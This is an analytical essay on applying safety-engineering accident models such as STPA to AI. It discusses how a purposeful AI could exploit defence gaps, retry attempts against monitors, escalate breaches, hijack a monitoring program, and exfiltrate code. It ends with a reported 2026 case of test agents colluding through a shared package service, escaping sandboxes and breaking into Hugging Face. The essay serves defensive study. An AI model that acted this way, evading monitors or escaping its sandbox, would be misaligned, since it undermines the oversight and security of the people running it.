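NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because of a misread signal. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) uses the loss as an example of an accident in which no part failed. The lander's software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well before landing. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated it as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres up.

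More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, because its sensors and software behaved as their designers expected. Likewise, the altimeter that probably misled the helicopter's crew over the Potomac could have passed every check.

Leveson also argues that investigators choose arbitrarily where a chain of events starts and how to explain the link from one event to the next. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the airplane turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong turn, including that the pilot did not check the new course, that the printed chart identified Rozo by the letter R, and that the airline had not warned its crews that beacons could share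 an identifier. An investigator could truthfully explain the turn as "pilot error", but that explanation alone would give the airline and the chart's publisher nothing to fix.

Leveson illustrates the harm this can do with the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972, a door that had looked properly closed came open in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. In March 1974, another DC-10's door opened the same way near Paris, and 346 people died. The case is weaker evidence against event chains than Leveson suggests. By her own account, the NTSB, the FAA's investigators and engineers at a subcontractor had all recommended design changes after the first incident, so ordinary methods had found the flaw. The manufacturer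 preferred a cheaper explanation, and it could have done that with any accident model.

Her main complaint is that chains leave out management and regulation. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. In the chain of events, a worker washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place, water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate, the tank's contents reacted violently, and the wind carried the gas into the city. But the plant had been losing money, and its managers had halved the maintenance and operating staff. To save more money, they had also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical below 5 °C. The chemical then sat at nearly 20 °C, so they raised the alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C. An audit two years before the accident had warned about leaking valves and missing disks.

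Leveson concludes that even if somebody had inserted the disk that day, something else would have set off an accident. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that a saboteur had let the water in. Whether they were right matters for legal liability but hardly affects her argument, because the plant was equally unprepared for a mistake and for sabotage.

### Is Swiss cheese another row of dominoes?

In the same book, Leveson writes that Reason "reinvented the domino model", with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. Andrew Hopkins, of the Australian National University, replies in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) by going back to what Heinrich and Reason wrote.

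Heinrich soon admitted that his dominoes need not all fall, since people with faults may act safely and an unsafe act may injure nobody. Hopkins thinks the dominoes were little more than an introductory image. Reason's model is even less like a row of falling dominoes, because it assumes that if one defence fails, the next will normally hold. Hopkins also rejects Leveson's claims that Reason looks for a single root cause, dwells on human error, and overlooks management and the distant past. Reason's latent conditions cover both management and the distant past.

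Bhopal fits the Swiss cheese model well. The plant's layers of defence included refrigeration, an alarm, a scrubber to neutralise the gas, a flare to burn it and a water curtain to bring it down. Each of these had a hole, and cost-cutting had opened at least two of the holes.

Hopkins thinks Leveson has confused two meanings of "cause", a sufficient condition for an accident (as in the domino model) and a necessary one (as in the Swiss cheese model). He accuses her of attacking a straw man. Leveson makes the same accusation against another safety theorist, Erik Hollnagel, in *Safety III* (2020).

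Hopkins's reading of Reason is clearly the better one. He is less convincing about shared weaknesses. He concedes that defences are often not independent, but says "this is not the fault of the model". But a row of separate slices makes it easy to forget what the slices have in common. Kroll and colleagues write that the Swiss cheese model assumes that failure is random, and someone who had seen only the picture might well think so. The familiar picture is the simpler of two in Reason's 1997 book, and it leaves out the organisational causes that the fuller one shows. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason's model developed over about ten years, which gives critics and defenders several versions to choose from.

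The remaining disagreement is over accidents like the loss of the Polar Lander. Reason's followers can call the review of the software's requirements a layer of defence and the missing sentence a hole in it. But "hole" then means whatever let the harm through, and engineers may not recognise it until afterwards. Hopkins calls Leveson's approach "very similar" to Reason's, which is mostly true of how the two explain past accidents. Her approach is an advance only if it helps engineers notice the missing sentence before the launch.

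### STAMP

Leveson's model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from a *safety constraint*, a limit the system must not cross, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A *controller* is a person, team, organisation or program responsible for enforcing a constraint. It influences a *controlled process* through *control actions* and learns what happened through *feedback*. To choose an action, it relies on a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state and how the process will respond.

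Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong. The tower controller in Washington believed that the helicopter's crew were watching the right jet, mainly because the instructor had said so. The instructor was wrong about where the jet was, and both acted reasonably given what they believed.

Controllers are themselves controlled by the levels above them. In Washington, the tower supervisor decided how to divide the work, the FAA drew the helicopter route and wrote the rules, and Congress oversaw the FAA. Each level sends instructions and resources down and needs accurate reports back. In STAMP, the FAA's failure to use its radar data to correct the route and the controller's failure to issue a proper safety alert are both inadequate control actions.

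Some constraints need no controller at all. Leveson's example is a high-voltage outlet behind a door that carries the circuit, so that opening the door cuts the power. She calls this a *passive* control. An *active* control has to detect the danger, measure it, work out what it means and respond, and it must finish before the loss occurs:

detection time + measurement time + diagnosis time + response time < time until the loss

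If an AI agent could do serious harm within a few seconds, a human supervisor would fail this test, however alert. The company would need an automatic control or, better, a passive one, such as giving the agent no connection to the system it could damage.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) is an early application of these ideas to AI. It draws seven lessons from Leveson's book and lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on a program's risk scores. The authorities had no constraint to prevent false accusations and no model of what one would do to a family. With a more accurate program, they might have accused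 fewer innocent families, but they would still have lacked both.

Another of his examples is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck and that drivers could leave it driving for long periods. The vision system therefore worked as designed, but there was no constraint to keep drivers from relying on it in situations where it could miss a deadly hazard.

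### An example of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to use STAMP before an accident. Suppose a company that stores medical records for clinics has an AI agent edit its software, and an engineer reviews each change before the agent releases it.

The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the company or its patients would find unacceptable, such as strangers learning a patient's medical details. The *hazard* that could lead to this loss is that the software will show a record to someone with no right to see it. This hazard exists even if no stranger has looked yet. Reversing it gives the safety constraint that the software must never show a record to someone with no right to see it.

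The second step is to draw the *control structure*. Here it is as a table:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The software | Edits code; releases changes | Test results |
| Reviewer | The agent | Approves changes; rejects changes | The agent's summaries; test results |
| On-call engineer | The live service | Withdraws a change; suspends the agent | Error alarms; complaints |
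| Head of engineering | The staff | Sets targets; assigns authority | Weekly number of changes released |
| Regulator | The company | Sets rules; imposes fines | Reports of data breaches |

The table shows two weaknesses. The reviewer learns about the agent's work mainly from the agent, and the head of engineering sees how many changes the reviewers approve but not how carefully they read them.

Third, the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For withdrawing a change, these might be:

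- *Not doing it.* The engineer leaves a change in place while it exposes records.
- *Doing it when it causes a hazard.* The change also contained a security repair, which the engineer removes along with everything else.
- *Doing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.* The engineer withdraws the change hours too late, or forgets to suspend the agent first, and the agent releases the change again.
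- *Doing it for the wrong length of time.* The engineer restores the change before anyone has corrected it.

The table lists ten control actions, so the analyst has 40 such questions to ask. Some will have no sensible answer and others will have several.

The *loss scenarios* come last and explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The engineer might withdraw a change too late because the alarm counts only software errors, and a page that shows a record to the wrong person loads without an error. Or a clinic may complain, but the engineer attributes the complaint to a misunderstanding because he wrongly believes that another part of the software checks permissions. Or he may understand the danger but need permission from the head of engineering, who does not want to disrupt a product launch.

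Each scenario suggests a requirement. The company could create a dummy account that keeps trying to open records it has no right to see, and raise an alarm if it succeeds. It could also let the engineer on call withdraw any change without asking for approval. But a stranger might open a record within minutes, and then even a prompt withdrawal would only limit the damage. A passive control would protect the records better. If the company encrypted each record so that only an authorised person's key could open it, the agent could delete a permission check without exposing anything.

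### The same case as a chain of events

Suppose the company skips this analysis and has an accident. An investigator might describe it as follows:

1. A manager asks the agent to speed up a slow page.
2. The agent removes a permission check that seems redundant.
3. The change passes every test, because no test tries to open a record without permission.
4. The reviewer reads the agent's summary and approves the change, which goes live at 10 a.m.
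5. Strangers begin opening records at 10:20.
6. A clinic complains at noon.
7. The engineer on call finds the cause by 1 p.m. and asks for permission to withdraw the change.
8. Permission arrives at 7 p.m., and he withdraws it.

This account contains information that STPA could not have supplied. The records were exposed for nine hours, and the engineer spent six of them waiting for permission. If the company wants to shorten the next exposure, it should start with that wait. The STPA analysis also identified his lack of authority, but as one scenario among dozens, with no indication that it would matter most. An investigation can also uncover facts that nobody thought to include in the diagram, such as a contractor who had disabled a test.

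On the other hand, the chain omits the head of engineering's targets, because they are not events. A good investigator who had read Reason would probably look for them anyway. He would be much less likely to consider that withdrawing a change could remove a security repair, because nobody in this accident withdrew a change too hastily. If the company responds by telling engineers to withdraw suspicious changes at once, that kind of accident becomes more likely. Analysts using STPA would have identified this risk, because the method also covers the harm that a safety measure can do.

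### What researchers have done with STPA

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examines a harder version of this case. An agent that nobody knows whether to trust works on an AI company's own research code, and the loss considered is the theft of that code. Mylius lists 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions, then traces four of the unsafe control actions to loss scenarios.

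In one scenario, staff detect the agent trying to send code outside the company but leave it running, because they are under pressure to finish an important project and believe closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff have no authority to overrule the research managers. The company loses the code even though the monitoring worked. In another scenario, a program sends a command to clear the agent's memory between tasks, but nothing checks that the memory is clear. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw.

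Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, written for the same imaginary company. STPA identified several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. This is only modest evidence for the method, because the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. When Mylius reviewed the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, however, they described no systematic method, only approaches such as workshops and expert discussions. Mylius recommends that a company assign one or two people to try STPA on a real system and compare what they find with the hazards it already knows.

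To make the method easier to apply, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI, arranged by part of the control loop, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*. The people in charge may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or may relax a rule because no accident has happened yet. They may underestimate what the AI can do, or overestimate it and give it a job it cannot handle. The AI may pursue goals of its own. The table also includes the case of an AI that understands the designers' aims better than its supervisor does and disregards an order that would cause harm.

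Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They report that it was straightforward to use and that many of its rows applied. They wrote the table and chose the example, so this is weak evidence of how well the table would work for other people.

They acknowledge other limits. The table covers one simple arrangement, in which people supervise an AI system already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and systems that improve themselves, which are among the cases that worry people most. They did not compare their approach with any other, and they say no method can guarantee to find every hazard. They call it "an open question" whether the approach would work for AI as capable as people, or more so. They suggest that even if such a system proved uncontrollable, trying to model its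 control could help the designers realise this and decide not to build it. That might happen, but anyone can draw an arrow labelled "switch off" without knowing whether the system would shut down, so the diagram could just as easily make an uncontrollable system look manageable.

Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), named after Leveson's book, applies the control structure to society as a whole. It draws on risk modelling that Sourbut did in 2024 at what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute, using one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point. Sourbut considers whether the controller at each level can sense, understand, decide and act. A company that deploys an agent senses the agent's actions mostly through logs, so if the logs were false, the company would not know what the agent was doing. A regulator may receive good information but have too few staff to make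 sense of it. The public may understand a danger but no longer have the economic or political power to act on it.

Feedback can also disappear without anybody meaning it to. Sourbut points out that as AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer people see what the company is doing, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. A manager who automated a research team's work might not think of this as a safety decision.

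Leveson would rather companies take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in if they will not, but she notes that standards can take years to write. If a standard takes three years and a company replaces its model every four months, the standard will be nine models out of date by the time it is finished. Sourbut adds that an AI system, unlike a valve, can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it.

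### Objections and replies

STPA produces no probabilities. A company with 300 loss scenarios and enough money to address 30 has to choose among them, and a regulator cannot tell from the list whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Leveson and Thomas reply that a failure has a meaningful probability only if it follows a statistical pattern, and that failures of software and people do not. Mylius points out that there is little data on severe AI accidents, and that a company can set priorities by tracing each unsafe action to the losses it could cause. Tracing helps less if a hundred scenarios all lead to the same catastrophe. Even a poor estimate may separate a likely scenario from a far-fetched one, so it seems sensible to find the scenarios with STPA and then roughly estimate the probabilities of the most serious ones with the probabilistic methods that Touzet and colleagues recommend.

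The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. The table for the medical records company leaves out the developer that supplies the AI agent, which could change the agent's behavior overnight by updating the model. None of the 40 questions would have revealed this. Leveson objects that investigators choose which events go into a chain, but an STPA analyst must choose the controllers in much the same way. Her defenders can answer that a diagram at least makes the choice visible, so a colleague can notice who is missing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to develop loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help with missing scenarios, but it is less clear that it would help with a missing controller.

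A long, orderly analysis may also reassure people more than it should. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case. Mylius cites the review as a reason to keep STPA focused on action, but also suggests that a safety case built from STPA can give confidence that it has missed no causes. Barrett and colleagues' warning that no method finds everything is easier to defend. A company could reduce the risk of false reassurance by requiring that every loss scenario lead either to a change in the system or to a written reason, signed by a named person, for not making one.

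The most serious objection is that there is little evidence that STPA prevents harm from AI. Mylius, Barrett and colleagues, and Sourbut all apply it on paper, to imaginary or simplified systems. The evidence from other fields is more encouraging. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. In some, they write, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. But these results are hard to assess, because the handbook gives no details and Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method.

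Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of its services. According to Google's report, doing this work at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate calls for some caution, because Thomas co-wrote the report and it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened. Still, this was little work for the benefit if the estimate is even half right, which is a fair answer to companies that think STPA would take too long.

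Researchers could repeat the blind comparisons on AI systems. They would give two groups of analysts a description of a company's systems as they stood the day before a real incident, and have one group use STPA and the other use fault trees. They would then count the actual causes each group identified. They would also have to count the false leads, because a group that listed a thousand possibilities would probably include the right ones by luck. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test case if they could find analysts who had not heard about it.

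## When the hazard itself looks for the gaps

A crack in a wing spreads at the same rate whether or not an inspection is due. Accident models rest on the assumption that hazards are like this, and get through only when holes in the defences happen to line up. A misaligned AI system that can plan might find the holes, or wait for them to line up.

The ability to wait can by itself make a hazard much more dangerous. Suppose a company has four layers of defence, and each is out of action for one hour in ten, at random and independently of the others. All four are then down together for one hour in 10,000. A storm that strikes once, at a random hour, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting no defence. Against the same defences, an agent that runs continuously and can tell when they are down would wait about 14 months on average for an hour when all four are down.

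### Shlegeris's argument

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this difference makes accident prevention a poor model for preventing an AI takeover. Shlegeris (2024), in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, grants that safety engineering is probably the most methodical field at showing that a system is unlikely to fail. He still disagrees with colleagues who consider it the closest analogy. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

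1. Safety engineers mostly deal with unexpected interactions among parts that they understand separately.
2. AI systems will probably not have much clear structure that people designed.
3. Safety engineering mostly does not involve an opponent, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from systems that work against their safeguards.
4. Safety engineering is therefore not the best guide to preventing an AI takeover.

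The first premise fits Three Mile Island well but the Aloha Airlines accident less well, because the Aloha engineers were wrong about how the airplane's skin would tear. AI developers are in a position closer to that of the Aloha engineers.

A reader disputed the second premise on the grounds that a model has billions of parameters, and therefore far more parts than most machines. Shlegeris answered that thinking about the parameters does not help predict what the model will do. People reason about the model as a whole, and at that level there are few pieces, all poorly understood. Kroll and colleagues would object to treating the model as one piece, because this hides the many inputs, components and human decisions that went into it. Either way, engineers can analyse what surrounds the model, such as its permissions, its reviewers and the servers it runs on, so the second premise limits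 safety engineering for AI without ruling it out.

The third premise matters most. Engineers can cope with a part they do not understand if they can measure how often it fails, but the measurement is of little use if the part behaves differently while being measured. Google made a similar distinction in its May 2024 safety framework. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes the framework's warning that systems acting "adversarially against humans" might require additional components.

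### When one breach weakens the next defence

In Leveson's control structures, each level restrains the one below it. Sourbut, in *Engineering a Safer World*, points out that a capable AI system could itself act on any of these levels, because someone told it to or because it was misaligned. It might deceive its supervisor, sabotage the research meant to make it safer, or influence the politicians who write the rules.

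One breach can make the next more likely. For example, if an agent copies itself to an outside computer, the copy no longer appears in the company's logs and is harder for a government to shut down. Sourbut describes loss of control as a series of such breaches and escalations, which may include a reckless decision to release a model or a failure to pass a law in time.

Suppose the first of four layers fails one time in ten, and each breach doubles the chance that the next layer fails. The chance that all four fail is

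0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0064

This is 64 times the figure for independent layers. But a breach can also alert people. If each breach halved the chance that the next layer failed, all four would fail only once in 640,000 times. Which figure is closer to the truth depends largely on whether anyone notices the first breach. Sourbut's examples also differ in plausibility. Getting around a badly designed monitor is much easier than capturing a regulator, and an agent that could do the first might be far from able to do the second.

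### Repeated attempts

A purposeful system may also try more than once, and small chances of success add up over many attempts, just as small chances of an accident add up over many years of running reactors. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent for 1,000 attempts and 63 percent for 10,000.

The system needs far fewer attempts if it can keep its progress. Suppose there are four layers, each attempt on a layer succeeds one time in ten, and the system never has to get past the same layer twice. It needs ten attempts per layer on average, so about 40 in all. If it had to get past all four layers in a single run, starting again after any failure, it would need 10,000 runs on average.

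Both results depend on the strong assumptions that the chance of success stays the same, nobody repairs a layer between attempts, and a failed attempt has no consequences. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. If "1 in 10,000" expresses an analyst's uncertainty about whether a gap exists at all, repeating the attempt changes little, because the gap is either there every time or never. A system that learned from its failures, however, would need fewer attempts than calculated.

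The assumption about consequences matters most. Suppose that each failed attempt has some chance of alerting people, who then stop the system for good, and that successful attempts go unnoticed. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that a failed attempt ends the matter, the chance of getting past one layer is

s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

With s at one in ten, the chance of eventually getting past all four layers is as follows.

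| Chance that a failed attempt ends the matter | Chance of getting past all four layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.01% |

The last row is the familiar 1 in 10,000, which comes from multiplying the failure rates of the four layers. The layers provide that much protection against a persistent opponent only if it gets no further attempts after a failure. A company gives up most of that protection if it sees an agent fail to get past a monitor, records that the monitor worked and restarts the agent.

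### How much of the danger is purposeful

Many AI failures involve no opponent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that ordinary safety engineering, including layered defences and gradual release, will significantly reduce such accidents.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such a failure at Starbucks in South Korea. According to the company's investigation, staff asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with the slogan on a tumbler, and the result was offensive because of its historical associations. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody added the offensive slogan later without submitting it for approval. Reason's model covers all of this, since the tool was not trying to get past anyone.

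Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether AI models tend to fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. If a programming agent fails a certain test on every run, its incoherence is zero. If it fails on one run in ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90 percent.

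Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

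This is useful evidence against the assumption that a more capable system must be more single-minded. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will not work against their safeguards. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are more than a year old, and in July 2026 newer agents sustained a real attack on Hugging Face. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Their measure is also limited, because an agent that evaded its monitor on one run in ten and behaved perfectly on the other nine would score 90 percent for incoherence, however purposeful the evasion was.

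A system can also find gaps without planning to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems using feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but their accuracy didn't improve. They had learned to exploit a weakness in the evaluators' judgment, which could have happened without the systems intending it.

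The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* illustrates layered defence with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, each of which lets some infections through. Viruses have no intentions, but they too adapt to defences, because variants that escape a vaccine spread at the expense of those that don't. Whether a hazard changes in response to defences therefore matters more to the people designing them than whether it has intentions. Metal fatigue doesn't change in response, a virus changes slowly, and an AI system may change during training or in the middle of a task.

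Sceptics about an AI takeover have a different objection. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that "misaligned" usually means only that a system has some undesirable goal, not that it would be willing to disempower humanity. An argument for that willingness must show that the system cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that it values something else so highly that the gain would outweigh the harm. This is a good reason not to infer catastrophe directly from misalignment. But an agent can work around a monitor without such extreme values, just as an employee who wants to go home early may prop open a fire door. The objection therefore bears more on how bad the outcome would be than on whether defences will face a hazard that adapts to them.

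### What security engineers already do

Security engineers have always had opponents, and they use layers too. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that layered defence in computer security has close counterparts in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and nuclear weapons design. Layers are still useful against an intelligent opponent, but they serve a different purpose. A bank relies on its door and safe to delay a burglar until somebody answers the alarm, rather than on the chance that he will fail independently at the door, the alarm and the safe. It still matters whether layers fail independently, which is why *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) studies whether different alignment techniques would fail together.

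Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević observe that safety and security engineering developed separately, and they argue for dealing with malfunction and malice together. STPA-Sec, an extension of Leveson's STPA, does this by adding deliberate acts only at the last step, when the analyst explains how each unsafe control action might come about. A supervisor might fail to suspend an agent because a log file was incomplete or because the agent had altered it. In both cases, the company needs a second source of information.

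*SAFE and Secure* describes another method, which separates the immediate effect of an error from its cause. A command that arrives too late has the same effect on a machine whether a faulty cable or an attacker delayed it. Analysts can therefore study the effect once instead of making separate lists of faults and attacks.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes STPA-Sec for overlooking security problems that are not also safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. An analyst can avoid this by listing disclosure as a loss, as in the example of the medical records company. The paper also criticizes the method for giving too little guidance on identifying what needs protecting, and this problem is harder to fix.

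Combining the two kinds of analysis helps people find ways a system could go wrong, but it does not show how likely each one is. An opponent will delay the command that matters, rather than delaying commands at random as a faulty cable does. The analysts must also think of what the opponent might do, which is harder when the opponent is more capable than they are.

### Germanwings flight 9525

The deliberate crash of Germanwings flight 9525 is a good test of these arguments because investigators who normally handle accidents examined it. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016).

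The cockpit door had to keep hijackers out but let the cabin crew in if the pilots collapsed. It was strong enough to resist bullets and forced entry, and the crew could enter an emergency code that would open it after 15 seconds. A hijacker might force someone to reveal that code, so a switch in the cockpit could override it and disable the keypad for five minutes. The designers had not considered that a hostile pilot might use the switch to keep the crew out.

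About half an hour after leaving Barcelona, the captain stepped out of the cockpit. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone buzzed to be let in, with more than six minutes remaining before the crash. Air traffic controllers called the airplane 11 times. Seven minutes after the crash, a French fighter took off to investigate. People in the cabin and on the ground had noticed something was wrong, but none of them could stop the descent.

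Shlegeris's third premise fits this crash well. The co-pilot waited until he was alone. The BEA wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," and here the cockpit door, a layer of defence, kept out the people who might have stopped him.

The crash also exposed a flaw in a calculation that regulators used to judge pilots' health. The "1% rule" starts from a target of one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours and allows medical incapacitation to account for a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours. It then makes two allowances. Incapacitation is dangerous mainly during the critical tenth of a flight, so the acceptable rate can be 10 times higher. A second pilot will fail to take over at most one time in a hundred, so it can be 100 times higher again:

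10⁻⁹ × 10 × 100 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 1 percent per year

The rule treats a year as roughly 10,000 hours. The BEA pointed out that the second pilot is no safeguard if he is locked out of the cockpit, or if the first is deliberately working against him. It therefore suggested a target at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01 percent per year, for mental disorders that might lead to such an act. The allowance for critical phases looks equally doubtful, since a pilot who intends to crash can do so from cruising altitude, as this one did. Without that allowance, the target would be 0.001 percent. The BEA doubted that medical checks could achieve even 0.01 percent.

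Detection had not improved with each attempt either. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captran was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet, which the BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. Controllers had already cleared the airplane to descend, so the selections attracted no attention. The airplane transmitted the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. The industry had also had a warning in November 2013, when a captain alone in the cockpit of a LAM Mozambique Airlines jet crashed it in Namibia in much the same way, killing 33 people. The European Aviation Safety Agency recommended keeping two people in the cockpit only after the Germanwings crash, although airlines in many countries already followed this practice.

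Even that remedy was partial. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his plane into the ground with his co-pilot beside him. Bringing another person into the cockpit also gives that person a chance to do harm. The BEA considered several new door designs, including fingerprint locks, but recommended none. It judged hijacking the greater threat, and each design would have weakened the protection against hijackers or added cost for little benefit.

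Instead, the BEA identified latent conditions. The medical system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between annual examinations. The co-pilot had reason to fear losing his licence, and his insurance would not have replaced his future income. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but no doctor told the authorities, and German rules did not make clear when public safety outweighed a patient's privacy. The BEA's 11 recommendations focused on conditions like these. Nobody can be sure that changing them would have prevented the crash, but it would have offered chances to keep the co-pilot out of the cockpit that day, which would have been much easier than stopping him once he was behind the door.

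The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an AI system could be harder to guard against than the co-pilot in some ways and easier in others. The co-pilot was one sick man who acted once, and he could withhold information from the medical system but not alter it. An AI system might make many attempts through many copies. But its developers decide what it can reach, and they can record far more of its behaviour than an airline can of a pilot's.

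### What survives an adversary

Accident analysis can still identify the conditions that gave a purposeful system its opportunity. If an agent used a password it never needed, the company should find out who gave it the password, whatever the agent intended. Leveson's preference for passive controls remains especially useful. Encryption, for example, protects medical records equally well from hostile and careless agents, without anyone having to work out which kind they are dealing with.

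Past performance can be weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a mechanical part. Ten thousand uneventful flights are good evidence that a hydraulic pump is reliable, because a pump cannot choose when to fail. An agent with ten thousand uneventful tasks behind it might be able to distinguish a test from real work, or might not yet have had an opportunity to cause harm. A company should still keep the record as evidence about ordinary mistakes, but should not multiply failure rates from it as if they also applied to deliberate acts.

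An average failure rate also hides how a defence performs at its worst. A monitor that misses one harmful action in ten at random is safer than one that misses every harmful action of a particular kind, even if both miss 10 percent in a test, because an opponent will look for the kind that the second monitor misses. Engineers already require an airliner to survive an engine failure at the worst moment of takeoff. For AI, they would have to assume that an agent also acts at the worst moment.

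Analysts should also consider how the hazard could use each defence. The Germanwings cockpit door passed every test of whether it would keep intruders out, but the co-pilot used it to lock out the captain. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a monitoring program with permission to read every file and suspend any other program. An agent that gained control of this program would have the access the company was trying to deny it.

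Finally, aviation publishes its weaknesses so that everyone can fix them, and a report about a cracked wing doesn't make other wings more likely to crack. AI developers train their models on published text, so a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor may reach later models as well as the engineers who need it. Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the maker of a faulty program first and publishing once a repair is available. This approach depends on there being a repair, and if the weakness is in how all current models behave, other companies may need to know about it long before anyone can fix it.

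## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident analysed as an accident

So far, the case for treating an AI system as a hazard that looks for gaps has rested on calculations and a human pilot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The two accounts contain enough detail to apply each accident model to the same facts.

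### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated computer environments called sandboxes. Many of these sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could fetch software from a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Many agents shared this service, which could reach the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. By 26 May, agents had exploited a weakness in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

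On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. The next day, staff traced a security alarm to agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The staff on call found that the agents were using the service as a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop.

Agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter access, which also happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

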